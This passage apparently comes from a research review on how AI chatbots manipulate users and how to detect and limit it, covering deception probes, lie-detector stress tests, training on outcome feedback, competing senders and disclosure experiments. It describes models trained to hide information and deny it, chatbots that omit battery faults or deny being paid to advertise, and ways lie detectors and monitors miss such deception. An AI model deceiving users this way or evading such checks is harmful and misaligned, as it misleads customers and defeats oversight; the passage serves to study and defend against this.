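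The researchers took the instructions from four earlier methods for spotting manipulation or unethical persuasion and had GPT-4o apply them to every conversation. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in belief change.

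The detectors may still have done their own task well, as the researchers point out. A conversation can be full of manipulative wording and leave the person's beliefs unchanged. The comparison also counted belief changes in either direction and included conversations where the chatbot had a benign aim or no hidden aim, so even a perfect detector's scores might not have closely matched the belief changes. But a low score from a text detector doesn't show that a chatbot has little influence.

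The researchers then asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating.

| Model | Correlation with the real change | Typical error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

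A negative bias means that the model underestimated how far beliefs moved towards agreement. Adding information about the participants' personalities and backgrounds made little difference, except with DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42.

The correlations are far better than those of the tactic detectors, but they make the predictions look more useful than they are. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22, hardly worse than the models' error. Part of the correlation may also come from the first rating, which the models were given. A participant who starts at 95 has little room to move up, so the first rating helps predict the change even without the conversation. Comparing the models with a prediction based only on the first rating would show how much the conversation adds.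 All four models are also old, and newer ones may predict better.

A detector that perfectly predicted belief change would still wrongly flag a good teacher. It would also miss a chatbot that talks a customer out of her well-founded doubts, if she ends the conversation as confident as she began.

### Looking inside the model

A developer, or an auditor with the developer's cooperation, can also examine the model itself. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, that researchers fit to examples of honest and dishonest answers. If the result for a new answer exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the answer as dishonest.

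In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in the code that set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

The probe would still be useful for choosing which conversations to read. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. The probe flags about 73 of the lies and 999 honest answers. Only about 7% of the flagged answers are lies, but a human reviewer has to read around 1,070 answers instead of 100,000.

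Cooney and colleagues then compared four kinds of detector:

- a language model that reads the reasoning the tested model writes before it answers;
- a classifier that uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when it answers follow-up questions;
- a probe like the one from 2025;
- a new probe that reads the activations after somebody asks the model whether it lied.

They began with models instructed to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly. The detectors did well, and generally better on more capable models. The harder test used 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, each version trained to hide something. One version treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate a user's sentence into French, it chooses feminine endings and writes in its reasoning that the user is female. When the user asks directly, it denies having any information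 about their gender.

On this test, the two probes and the classifier did much worse. Cooney and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Their median scores had been 0.81 to 0.85 with instructed lies. With trained lies, the new probe scored 0.65 and the other two scored 0.50 and 0.52. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose written reasoning revealed what they were hiding. It would miss a lie that a model didn't reason about openly.

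### Why it is hard to test a lie detector

Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. If researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or may repeat the words without representing them as false. Neither case involves a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Earlier successes and failures of lie detection on such models are therefore hard to interpret.

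However, checking what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can test a detector only on lies they have already exposed by other means, and the most important lies may be ones nobody can expose. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has some harmful goal. They think detectors could still plausibly help as one of several auditing tools.

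A related weakness of reading transcripts is that they may not reveal lies about what a model knows. If a chatbot claims not to know how long a battery lasts, nothing in the conversation shows whether that is true. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of test cases, but it couldn't detect lies of this kind.

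### What sets off a probe

A probe can also respond to something that merely tends to accompany lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control test in which researchers gave a model either honest or dishonest instructions and then inserted an answer that made no claim. Probes could still tell the two cases apart, because they were detecting the instruction. In a game where the model wrote its own answers, such probes didn't consistently rank actual lies above honest answers.

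Wording can also cause false alarms. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), simple probes often fail when statements change from positive to negative, because they confuse lying with negation. Such a probe could flag a chatbot for honestly telling a customer that the battery does *not* last two hours. One remedy is to measure truth and negation separately.

Role-play also causes problems for lie detectors, as the full title of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) indicates. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, and Cooney and colleagues warn that a model instructed to play a character may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs.

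Detectors that don't look at activations make comparable errors. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced a method that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for patterns in its answers that indicate lying. The method didn't flag truthful models when researchers inserted wrong answers as if the models had given them, so it was detecting more than factual errors. But it could flag a model that had been instructed to lie and hadn't yet done so, and miss one that had lied once and wouldn't do so again. It seems to detect a disposition to lie, which is useful but doesn't establish whether a particular answer was a lie.

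### True statements that mislead

All of these methods look mainly for lies, but a sender can manipulate people without lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* observes that developers present some probes as deception detectors but effectively train them to detect lies. There is no reason to expect a probe fitted to true and false statements to react when the vacuum-cleaner chatbot correctly praises the suction. If asked whether it had lied, the chatbot could truthfully answer no.

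Some researchers ask the model a broader follow-up question, such as whether its response was deceptive, and apply a probe to its reaction. This might catch a misleading omission if the model represents its own silence as deceptive. But a chatbot that learned from sales figures to avoid the subject of batteries may not represent its silence that way. The 13 models in the study by Cooney and colleagues are weak evidence about such a chatbot, because they learned to hide things by imitating written examples in which the reasoning stated what to conceal, not from customers' reactions.

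A flag from a probe is therefore a reason to examine a conversation more closely, and the absence of a flag is weak evidence of honesty. An auditor of the quiet chatbot would learn more from the product record than from a probe, because the record shows what the chatbot left out even if nothing inside the model marks the omission as a lie.

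## Which training and design choices limit manipulation?

After an auditor discovers that a chatbot keeps quiet about short battery lives, the developer can try to stop it by changing what the chatbot earns reward for, or the customer can pay it for good advice. The customer can also consult other sources, such as an independent review, a rival's chatbot or a certified test result. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from theory and experiments with small learning agents. Only one of the experiments below trained language models and then tested them on people.

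### Adding the receiver's payoff to the reward

Lin and colleagues point out that a sender could maximize the sum of its own reward and the receiver's. They don't test this, but the letter game shows what it would do. Suppose the professor earns his own payoff plus *w* times the recruiter's. Each strong student hired is then worth 1 + *w* to him, and each weak one 1 − *w*.

If *w* is below 1, the professor still gains from every weak student hired, so his best committed policy is still to recommend half of them. At *w* = 1, when both interests count equally, he no longer cares whether weak students get hired. He prefers to be honest only when *w* is above 1, and the recruiter then believes him without a promise. A developer who gave the recruiter's interests 90% as much weight as the professor's would therefore not reduce manipulation at all.

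The garage responds more gradually. If it bears its own loss plus *w* times the owner's, its ideal order drops from θ + *b* to θ + *b*/(1 + *w*). With *b* = 0.1 and *w* = 1, its bias halves to 0.05, which allows three useful words instead of two.

This measure depends on an accurate figure for the receiver's payoff, which a customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat doesn't provide.

### Requiring a minimum benefit

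Under the obedience constraint, the recruiter only has to do no worse by following a letter than by ignoring it. A developer can demand more. If the recruiter must gain at least *m* per student on average, then

1/3 − 2*q*/3 ≥ *m*, so *q* ≤ 1/2 − 3*m*/2

With a margin of *m* = 0.1, the professor can recommend at most 35% of the weak students. He then earns 0.57 per student instead of 0.67, and the recruiter gains the 0.1 that the professor loses. With *m* = 1/3, the professor has to be completely honest, and no policy could satisfy a larger margin.

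Lin and colleagues tested a margin of this kind in their letter game, varying its size and the strength of the penalty for falling short. Increasing either one raised the honesty metric for the sender's signals. Honesty stopped rising at a margin of about 0.15, where they describe the sender as very honest. They apply the margin to all pairs of messages together, so their 0.15 is not equivalent to a margin of 0.15 per student.

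They introduced the margin for a different purpose, to give a far-sighted recruiter a reason to trust the letters instead of refusing to hire until the letters became more honest.

The developer has to know the receiver's payoff here too. In the experiment, an extra network learned to estimate it from the recruiter's actual rewards, but a shop can't observe its customers' rewards. An average margin can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose the professor writes honest letters to 98% of recruiters and recommends every student to a credulous 2%, who each lose 1/3 per student. The average benefit is still 0.32, close to the maximum of 0.33. To guard against targeting, a developer would have to identify the groups and apply the margin to each one separately.

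### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

When a customer rates a chat before her purchase arrives, her rating reflects how well she expects the purchase to turn out. The chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating, and it earns the reward even if the purchase later disappoints her. Several proposals try to keep the reward from depending on those expectations.

Liang and colleagues, who found that training on immediate satisfaction made shopping assistants misleading, also tested a remedy. The simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution she needed, before the customer gives feedback. The simulator's prediction may be wrong, but nothing the assistant says can change it if the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The assistant can still earn reward by changing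 the customer's beliefs if this leads her to a better purchase. This is an advantage over cutting off all influence, which left the sender in one of Sahbane and colleagues' games with nothing useful to say.

A study with 200 people compared the two kinds of training. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked an assistant based on Llama-3-8B about three products and decided whether to buy one. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

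| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally at the end of the chat, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The honest assistant also did somewhat better on general tests of truthfulness, though its training covered only shopping.

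This is the best evidence in this section that a change to training reduces misleading advice from a language model. But the models were small, the study used ten scenarios with answers written in advance, and the participants weren't shopping for themselves. The method also covers only outcomes that someone thinks to simulate. Participants learned whether a product met a single stated requirement, so their feedback wouldn't reward an assistant for mentioning other faults, such as a vacuum cleaner being unbearably loud. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their feedback wouldn't penalise an assistant for talking someone out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that unfold over many steps would need a more elaborate simulation.

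Other proposals come from research on recommender systems, which might change people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) reviews three of them. In one, the system serves content based on the preferences the user would have had without the system, so it gains nothing by changing her actual preferences. Another stops the system from using a change in the user's preferences as a means to its goal. The third penalises "unnatural" changes in preferences.

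*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how designers could penalize a recommender for changing users' preferences in unwanted ways. The designer trains a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, then compares the predicted changes with a set of "safe shifts", such as those that would happen without the recommender. In simulations, recommenders that stayed close to the safe shifts avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. The simulations did not test chatbots.

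It is hard to decide which changes to people's preferences and beliefs are safe. Someone may be glad that a music service taught her to like jazz. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that a system can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. Beliefs raise a similar problem. If a shop judged its chatbot by what the customer would have believed without it, the chatbot would get no credit for correcting her mistakes. Beliefs, unlike tastes, can be checked for accuracy, but only by someone who knows the truth.

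### Paying the sender for honest advice

A receiver can also share its reward with the sender, so that the sender gains when the receiver does. Sreenivas and Larson tested this in the grid world of apples and diamonds. At the start of each episode, the sender offers a contract that states how often it will give the advice that is best for the receiver (*p*) and what share of the receiver's reward it wants (*c*). The receiver can accept the contract or go without advice.

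The sender compares what honesty costs it with what it earns from the receiver's gain. Full honesty is its best policy only if *c* exceeds

(sender's loss from honest advice) / (receiver's gain from honest advice)

where both compare the advice that is best for the receiver with the advice that is best for the sender. In the letter game, honesty costs the professor 2/3 per student and gains the recruiter 2/3, so the threshold is 1. The recruiter would have to hand over its whole payoff to get honest letters. As this predicts, contracts didn't make the letters more honest in the experiment. They raised the professor's average only from 0.54 to 0.55 and lowered the recruiter's from 0.06 to 0.02.

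In the grid world at low visibility, the threshold calculated from the rewards earned without contracts is roughly 0.7 when the angle between the two agents' interests is 45 degrees. At 90 degrees it is about 1.1, so no share is large enough. The table shows average results per episode without and with contracts.

| Angle and visibility | Receiver's reward | Sender's reward | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|---|
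| 0°, low | 53.72 → 6.31 | 53.72 → 78.49 | 74.79 → 64.04 |
| 45°, low | 33.24 → 5.52 | 49.54 → 69.26 | 53.32 → 58.77 |
| 90°, low | −6.26 → −3.42 | 47.67 → 34.78 | 14.59 → 24.63 |
| 0°, high | 53.67 → 20.13 | 53.67 → 80.95 | 74.74 → 71.78 |
| 45°, high | 46.59 → 20.78 | 32.20 → 56.67 | 67.81 → 67.83 |
| 90°, high | 35.34 → 20.15 | −3.42 → 6.47 | 56.62 → 63.09 |

At 45 degrees and low visibility, payment did improve the sender's advice, and the receiver collected more apples. But the receiver still ended up with a sixth of its former reward, because the sender typically demanded at least 80% of what the receiver earned.

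At 0 degrees, the sender and receiver wanted exactly the same thing, so the sender would have given perfect advice without charging. When it could charge, it took most of the receiver's reward, and their combined reward fell from 107 to 85, presumably because the receiver turned down some of the offers.

The share of the receiver's earnings that the sender can ask for depends on what the receiver could earn alone, not on what the sender gives up to provide the information. At low visibility, a receiver without advice earns −20.81, so it does better to accept even a contract that leaves it with nothing. At high visibility, it earns 11.69 without advice. The sender could ask for shares in steps of 0.2. A share of 0.8 would leave the receiver 10.7, so it would do better to refuse, while a share of 0.6 would leave it 21.5. When the sender's and receiver's interests were reasonably close, the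 sender learned to ask for 0.6.

Contracts therefore reduce reward most for the receivers that most need advice, and less for more capable ones. For the receiver that searched the grid systematically, contracts lowered the reward at 0 degrees and low visibility only from 48.46 to 24.91.

Some of this comes from the set-up, in which a single sender made take-it-or-leave-it offers and nobody could break a contract. A second sender would probably have lowered the price. In practice, the two sides would also need to agree on how much the receiver had gained. A customer can't easily hand over a fifth of the benefit of a good vacuum cleaner, and if she pays a share of the purchase price instead, she is again paying a commission on sales.

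### Giving the receiver her own information

As in the grid world, a receiver with an independent source of information is harder to steer, because she can use that source instead if the advice is poor.

But a sender can adapt to the source. Suppose the recruiter gives her own test to 480 students, 160 of whom are strong. Of the strong students, 75% pass, and of the weak ones, 25% pass. The payoffs below are totals for all 480 students.

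| Recruiter's information | Students hired | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 200 | 40 |
| Test and honest letters | 160 | 160 |
| Test and the professor's usual letters | 160 | 80 |
| Test and letters adapted to it | 230 | 40 |

The usual letters leave the recruiter 50% confident in each recommended student, so she hires only those who also pass the test. This result is worse for the professor than if the recruiter had received no letters.

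If he knows how the test works, he can write two kinds of letter. He gives glowing letters to 60 strong students and 20 weak ones, which leaves her confident enough to hire them even if they fail the test. Everyone else gets a lukewarm letter, which makes it just worthwhile to hire those who pass. She now hires 230 students and gains nothing from the letters beyond what the test alone gave her.

The professor can find this policy without seeing the test. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, prove that a sender can learn what an outside source reveals by watching only what the receiver does. Here, the professor would try letters that leave the recruiter with different levels of confidence that a student is strong. Below 25% she hires nobody, from 25% she hires 75% of the strong students and 25% of the weak ones, and from 75% she hires everyone.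 From these jumps he can work out how often each kind of student passes the test. Vurankaya and Topcu use a form of binary search to find the jumps, and give the example of a marketplace whose customers all consult the same review site.

The result is a serious objection to relying on one well-known source, but the sender needs a lot of practice. Its average shortfall per customer is guaranteed to shrink with the fourth root of the number of customers, ignoring slowly growing factors, so making the shortfall ten times smaller may take 10,000 times as many customers. Working out the final policy can also take an impractical amount of computation. The proof assumes that the receiver has only two possible actions, that the sender already knows the receiver's prior and what she wants, and that the source never changes. A customer who switched between review sites would be harder to learn about.

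The test also protects a recruiter who understands the letters. She can go by the test alone, so she never does worse than 40, compared with 0 if she had no test. She loses this guarantee if the sender can tamper with the source, for instance by planting reviews.

### Letting senders compete

Two AI systems with different goals may each have a reason to reveal what the other would hide. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems that favour different companies' drugs.

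Suppose that of 100 patients, 50 need company A's drug and 50 need company B's, but the doctor can't tell who needs which. Each company's system gains a point for every patient who gets the right drug. It also gains a point for every patient who gets its own company's drug and loses a point for every patient who gets the rival's.

If only A's system is available, it recommends A's drug to everyone and scores 50 + 100 = 150. The doctor gets 50 patients right, which is no better than guessing. Now suppose B's system is also available, and the doctor tries both and then relies on whichever serves her better. B's system scores 50 − 100 = −50 while she uses A's. If B's system gives honest advice, she switches to it, all 100 patients get the right drug, and it scores 100.

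The same reasoning rules out any stable outcome with mistakes. The two companies' biases cancel, so their systems' scores always add up to twice the number of patients treated correctly. If that number is below 100, at least one system scores less than 100 and could reach 100 by becoming honest and gaining the doctor's trust.

Collina and colleagues prove a general version. If the user's objective is always within ε of some weighted average of the senders' objectives, apart from a constant, then in equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system. This holds even if nobody knows the weights and no single sender is well aligned.

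Competition between senders doesn't limit manipulation when they share a bias. Two professors who both gain from every hire can both recommend half of their weak students, and neither has a reason to be more honest, because that would lead to fewer hires. Similarly, chatbots that all earn commission on vacuum cleaners may recommend different ones, but none gains if the customer keeps her old one.

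To see how often the condition holds, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and rate films using 100 wordings of the same prompt. The best weighted mix of these versions had about half the error of the best single version on ethics and about a quarter of its error on films. This is encouraging only if real systems' errors are scattered in the same way. Errors from rewording a prompt can cancel out, but if companies all profit from longer conversations, their systems share an error that no mix can remove.

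They also computed equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six senders. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second sender usually helped the user considerably. These calculations assume that the user knows every sender's policy and reasons correctly, which real users don't. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) likewise cautions that broad claims about equilibria with several senders are delicate.

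*Debate* makes AI systems compete over a single question. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, as Collina and colleagues describe it, two systems take turns arguing about a claim and a person picks the winner. Each system gains only by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors. For example, a rival's chatbot would mention the twenty-five-minute battery. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but if the judge can't tell a sound rebuttal from a confident denial, the more persuasive system wins. Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong arguments more convincing to hurried readers, so debate would help only if it improved rebuttals at least as much. Debate also doesn't reveal facts that neither system knows or has a reason to raise.

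### Demanding evidence

A single sender may have to reveal everything if it can prove what it says and the receiver treats silence with suspicion. Suppose vacuum cleaners run for 30, 60, 90 or 120 minutes, and each run time is equally common. Each seller can show a certified test result or stay silent, but can't fake a result. Customers pay according to the run time they expect.

If every seller stayed silent, customers would expect an average of 75 minutes, so sellers of the 90- and 120-minute cleaners would do better to show their results. Customers would then expect an average of 45 minutes from the silent sellers, so the seller of the 60-minute cleaner would show its result too. Only the seller of the 30-minute cleaner would stay silent, and customers would correctly take silence to mean 30 minutes.

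This chain can break in several places:

- **Some sellers have no result to show.** If half of them never had their cleaners tested, silence is sometimes innocent. Customers then expect 65 minutes from a silent seller, and those with results of 30 or 60 minutes can hide among the untested.
- **Testing is expensive.** If a certificate costs as much as 20 minutes of run time is worth, the 60-minute seller does better to stay silent, because customers who expect 45 minutes from silence pay it more than the 40 it would have left.
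- **Customers are trusting.** If they take silence to mean an average cleaner, sellers with results below 75 minutes keep quiet.
- **Customers don't think of the question.** Someone who has never wondered about battery life won't notice that the seller hasn't mentioned it.

An AI shopping agent could avoid the last two problems more reliably than a person. Its developer could give it a list of attributes to ask about and tell it to assume the worst about any that the seller doesn't document. Assuming the worst would also penalise honest sellers who couldn't afford the tests.

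### What somebody has to know

All of these measures require some knowledge of what is good for the receiver, but they differ in how much is needed and who must have it. Measures that change the sender's reward require the developer to know what the receiver wants and to be willing to act on it at some disadvantage to itself. Independent sources, competition and evidence require less of the developer and more of the receiver, who has to work out which advice serves her.

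| Measure | What somebody must know about the receiver's interests | Who must know it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding her payoff to the reward | How much she gains or loses from each action, and how to weigh this against the sender's payoff | The developer |
| Minimum benefit | How much better she does by following the messages, for each group of receivers | The developer |
| Feedback after the outcome | Which outcomes matter to her | Whoever designs the simulation |
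| Penalising induced changes | Which changes in her tastes or beliefs she would welcome | The developer |
| Payment | How much she actually gained | Both sides of the contract |
| Independent source | Which facts affect her choice | The receiver |
| Competing senders | Which sender serves her best, after trying them | The receiver |
| Debate | Which of the disputed points matter, and which argument is sound | The judge |
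| Verifiable evidence | Which facts to ask about, and what the seller would want to hide | The receiver or her agent |

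## Does transparency protect the receiver?

Several of the measures above work only if the customer can judge which advice is in her interest. A seller could help by telling her more about the chatbot. How much this protects her depends on what the seller discloses, whether she notices it and whether she can act on it.

### Four kinds of disclosure

The shop with the vacuum-cleaner chatbot could disclose four different things:

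- that the customer is talking to an AI system;
- who pays for the chatbot;
- what it earns reward for, which is a sale and not a satisfied customer;
- its signalling policy, which is to say almost nothing about short battery lives.

Only knowing the chatbot's policy would let the customer interpret its silence correctly. The policy is also the hardest thing to disclose, because a language model's policy is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. The shop could instead publish test results, for example that the chatbot mentioned the battery in 2 of 100 conversations about cleaners with a short battery life.

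### What knowing the policy is worth

A receiver may gain nothing even from knowing the sender's full policy. In the letter game, the recruiter knows the professor's full policy, and her payoff is still 0. She can refuse to follow the letters, but she can't make the professor write more honest ones.

Disclosure does protect the recruiter from a loss. If she wrongly believes that the professor is honest, he recommends everyone and she loses 1/3 per student. Knowing his policy saves her that loss and also changes what he does, because she would hire nobody if she knew that he recommended everyone. Disclosure alone doesn't give her the further 1/3 per student that she would gain from honest letters.

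If she knew only that the professor gains from every hire, she could avoid the loss by ignoring his letters, which would get her 0. But if he recommends only a quarter of the weak students, ignoring him means giving up a gain of 1/6 per student. A receiver who knows the sender's incentive can avoid exploitation, but she has to know his policy to tell when biased advice is still worth following.

### Labels that identify an AI

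Most experiments have tested the simplest disclosure, that a message comes from an AI system. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. Older participants were a partial exception, responding less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

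*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent card and a banner identifying the content as AI-generated, modelled on the notice that EU law now requires. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

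Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of people who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. Most of them learned something from the label, and it still made no difference. Readers may reasonably care more about the quality of an argument than about who wrote it.

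Other studies have found that people think less of messages labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which participants judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message don't reliably show how much it changes their minds.

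### Disclosing who pays

Advertising inside a chatbot's answers is harder to recognise than a banner beside them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from their messages and worked suitable products into its replies. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and had them spend about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Participants used an ordinary version, one with undisclosed advertisements, or one that showed a "Sponsored" link in the corner of any reply containing an advertisement.

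About half of the people shown the labelled version didn't notice the label, and no more than four clicked on it to see why they had received the advertisement. Many participants noticed brand names but took them for ordinary suggestions or for sources that made the answer more credible. With GPT-4o, people rated the version with undisclosed advertisements as more helpful and credible than the version without any. The labelled version scored lower than the undisclosed one. Only about 30 people used each combination of model and version, so these differences are uncertain. If they are real, a company that labels its advertisements clearly will look less trustworthy than a rival that hides them.

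Around 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues suggest building explanations and advertising controls into the conversation, because people look for them there. This would be more convenient than a link, but the customer would have to rely on the sender to describe its own bias.

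The study measured opinions of the chatbot and its products, not purchases, but Salvi and colleagues measured choices in their e-book experiment. In one version, they warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books as sponsored. Of these participants, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of those who had no warning. The difference could be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of around 12 percentage points.

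The promoted books were a random fifth of the catalogue, so promotion was no sign of quality. A reader who fully allowed for this would have chosen a promoted book much less often, unless the chatbot was also good at matching those books to her taste. Participants' later decisions also suggest that the labels left them poorly informed. They could keep their book or take a dollar, and could change their decision after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the promoted books. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after the explanation, whether or not they had seen labels. If the labels had already made the promotion clear, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group.

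Even if only some people notice a disclosure, it could protect the rest, as sceptical recruiters protected credulous ones in the letter game. But a "Sponsored" label reveals far less than disclosing the system's policy would. A customer who asks a chatbot whether it is advertising to her also reveals that she is suspicious, so the chatbot can adjust its reply to her and keep steering other customers.

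### Disclosing the goal

In a third group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added the chatbot's instructions to the card. Participants could read which position it would argue for, that it would persuade them with facts and evidence, and that it had been instructed not to reveal this goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it.

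This is the best evidence that disclosure can reduce an AI system's influence on people. But the card disclosed the goal, the method and the order to conceal together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The effect might also weaken once people get used to such cards. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, whereas people who received such a warning from a real campaign might leave.

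A smaller effect does not necessarily mean that participants were better informed, since some may have dismissed sound arguments because they distrusted the campaign. Factual questions could test whether the card made people's beliefs more accurate.

More general warnings seem to do less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test of three labels on a flattering chatbot. A basic AI label had no measurable effect on what people thought of the chatbot. Warnings that it was sycophantic slightly lowered people's trust in it and their wish to use it again, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. The campaign card may have worked better because it named the exact conclusion to be wary of, while people warned about flattery still have to work out which praise they deserve.

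Publishing a chatbot's instructions would also not reveal what it has learned from reward. The vacuum-cleaner chatbot doesn't mention batteries, although nobody told it to leave them out, so its instructions could contain nothing objectionable. The shop would have to disclose that it trained the chatbot by rewarding sales, and the customer would still have to guess how that training affects what the chatbot says. None of the experiments above tested this kind of disclosure.

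### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure was a popular remedy for biased advice long before chatbots. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observes that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. Yet *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. People who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest generally don't discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, partly because they expect people to discount their advice and partly because they feel that the warning gives them moral permission.

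Suppose a battery lasts 60 minutes, but the seller claims 80 and customers believe it. After the seller discloses its commission, customers subtract 10 minutes from whatever it claims. If it still claims 80, they believe 70, which is closer to the truth than before, but if it now claims 100, they believe 90, which is further away. Disclosure leaves customers worse informed whenever the seller's exaggeration grows by more than the amount they subtract.

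Later research is mixed. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers tested both motives for exaggeration in further experiments and again concluded that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with a reputation to protect informed clients about the value of jars of coins. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker noted that feedback, sanctions and social norms seem to reduce the harm in other experiments. But they argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

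That criticism may also apply to the campaign card, which stated that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. Few companies would describe their products so bluntly.

The experiments on AI disclosure also leave out the adviser's reaction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about which participants had seen the card, so it couldn't argue harder with those who had. A trained chatbot doesn't need a sense of moral permission to argue harder. If a company kept training it on customers who had read a disclosure, training would favour whatever messages still worked on them. The learning algorithm in the garage example kept exaggerating for a similar reason, but the car owner in that example always corrected fully for the exaggeration, which real people don't.

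### Policies that are easy to learn

A receiver can also learn the sender's policy from experience, without the sender stating it. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a sender that sticks to one policy and a receiver who learns the truth after each round. She counts how often each message has been right and assumes it will be right equally often in the future.

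They prove a limit on how much the sender loses, on average, because the receiver has to learn its policy. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its loss in round *k* is at most

Σ √(*P*(*m*)/*k*) × *ν*(*m*)/*d*(*m*)

where the sum runs over all messages. *P*(*m*) is how often the sender uses message *m*, and *ν*(*m*) measures how uncertain the truth remains after that message. *d*(*m*) is the distance between the belief that the message should produce and the nearest belief at which the receiver would be indifferent between two actions. A policy is therefore easier to learn if it has few messages, if each message settles most of the question, and if the best response to each is clearly better than the alternatives.

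The professor's best policy leaves the recruiter exactly 50% confident that a recommended student is strong, so *d* is zero for a recommendation and the formula gives no useful limit. A recruiter who relies on her records will find, purely by chance, that slightly more or slightly fewer than half of the recommended students were strong, and she will hire or refuse accordingly. The table applies the model to four policies, each of which recommends all the strong students.

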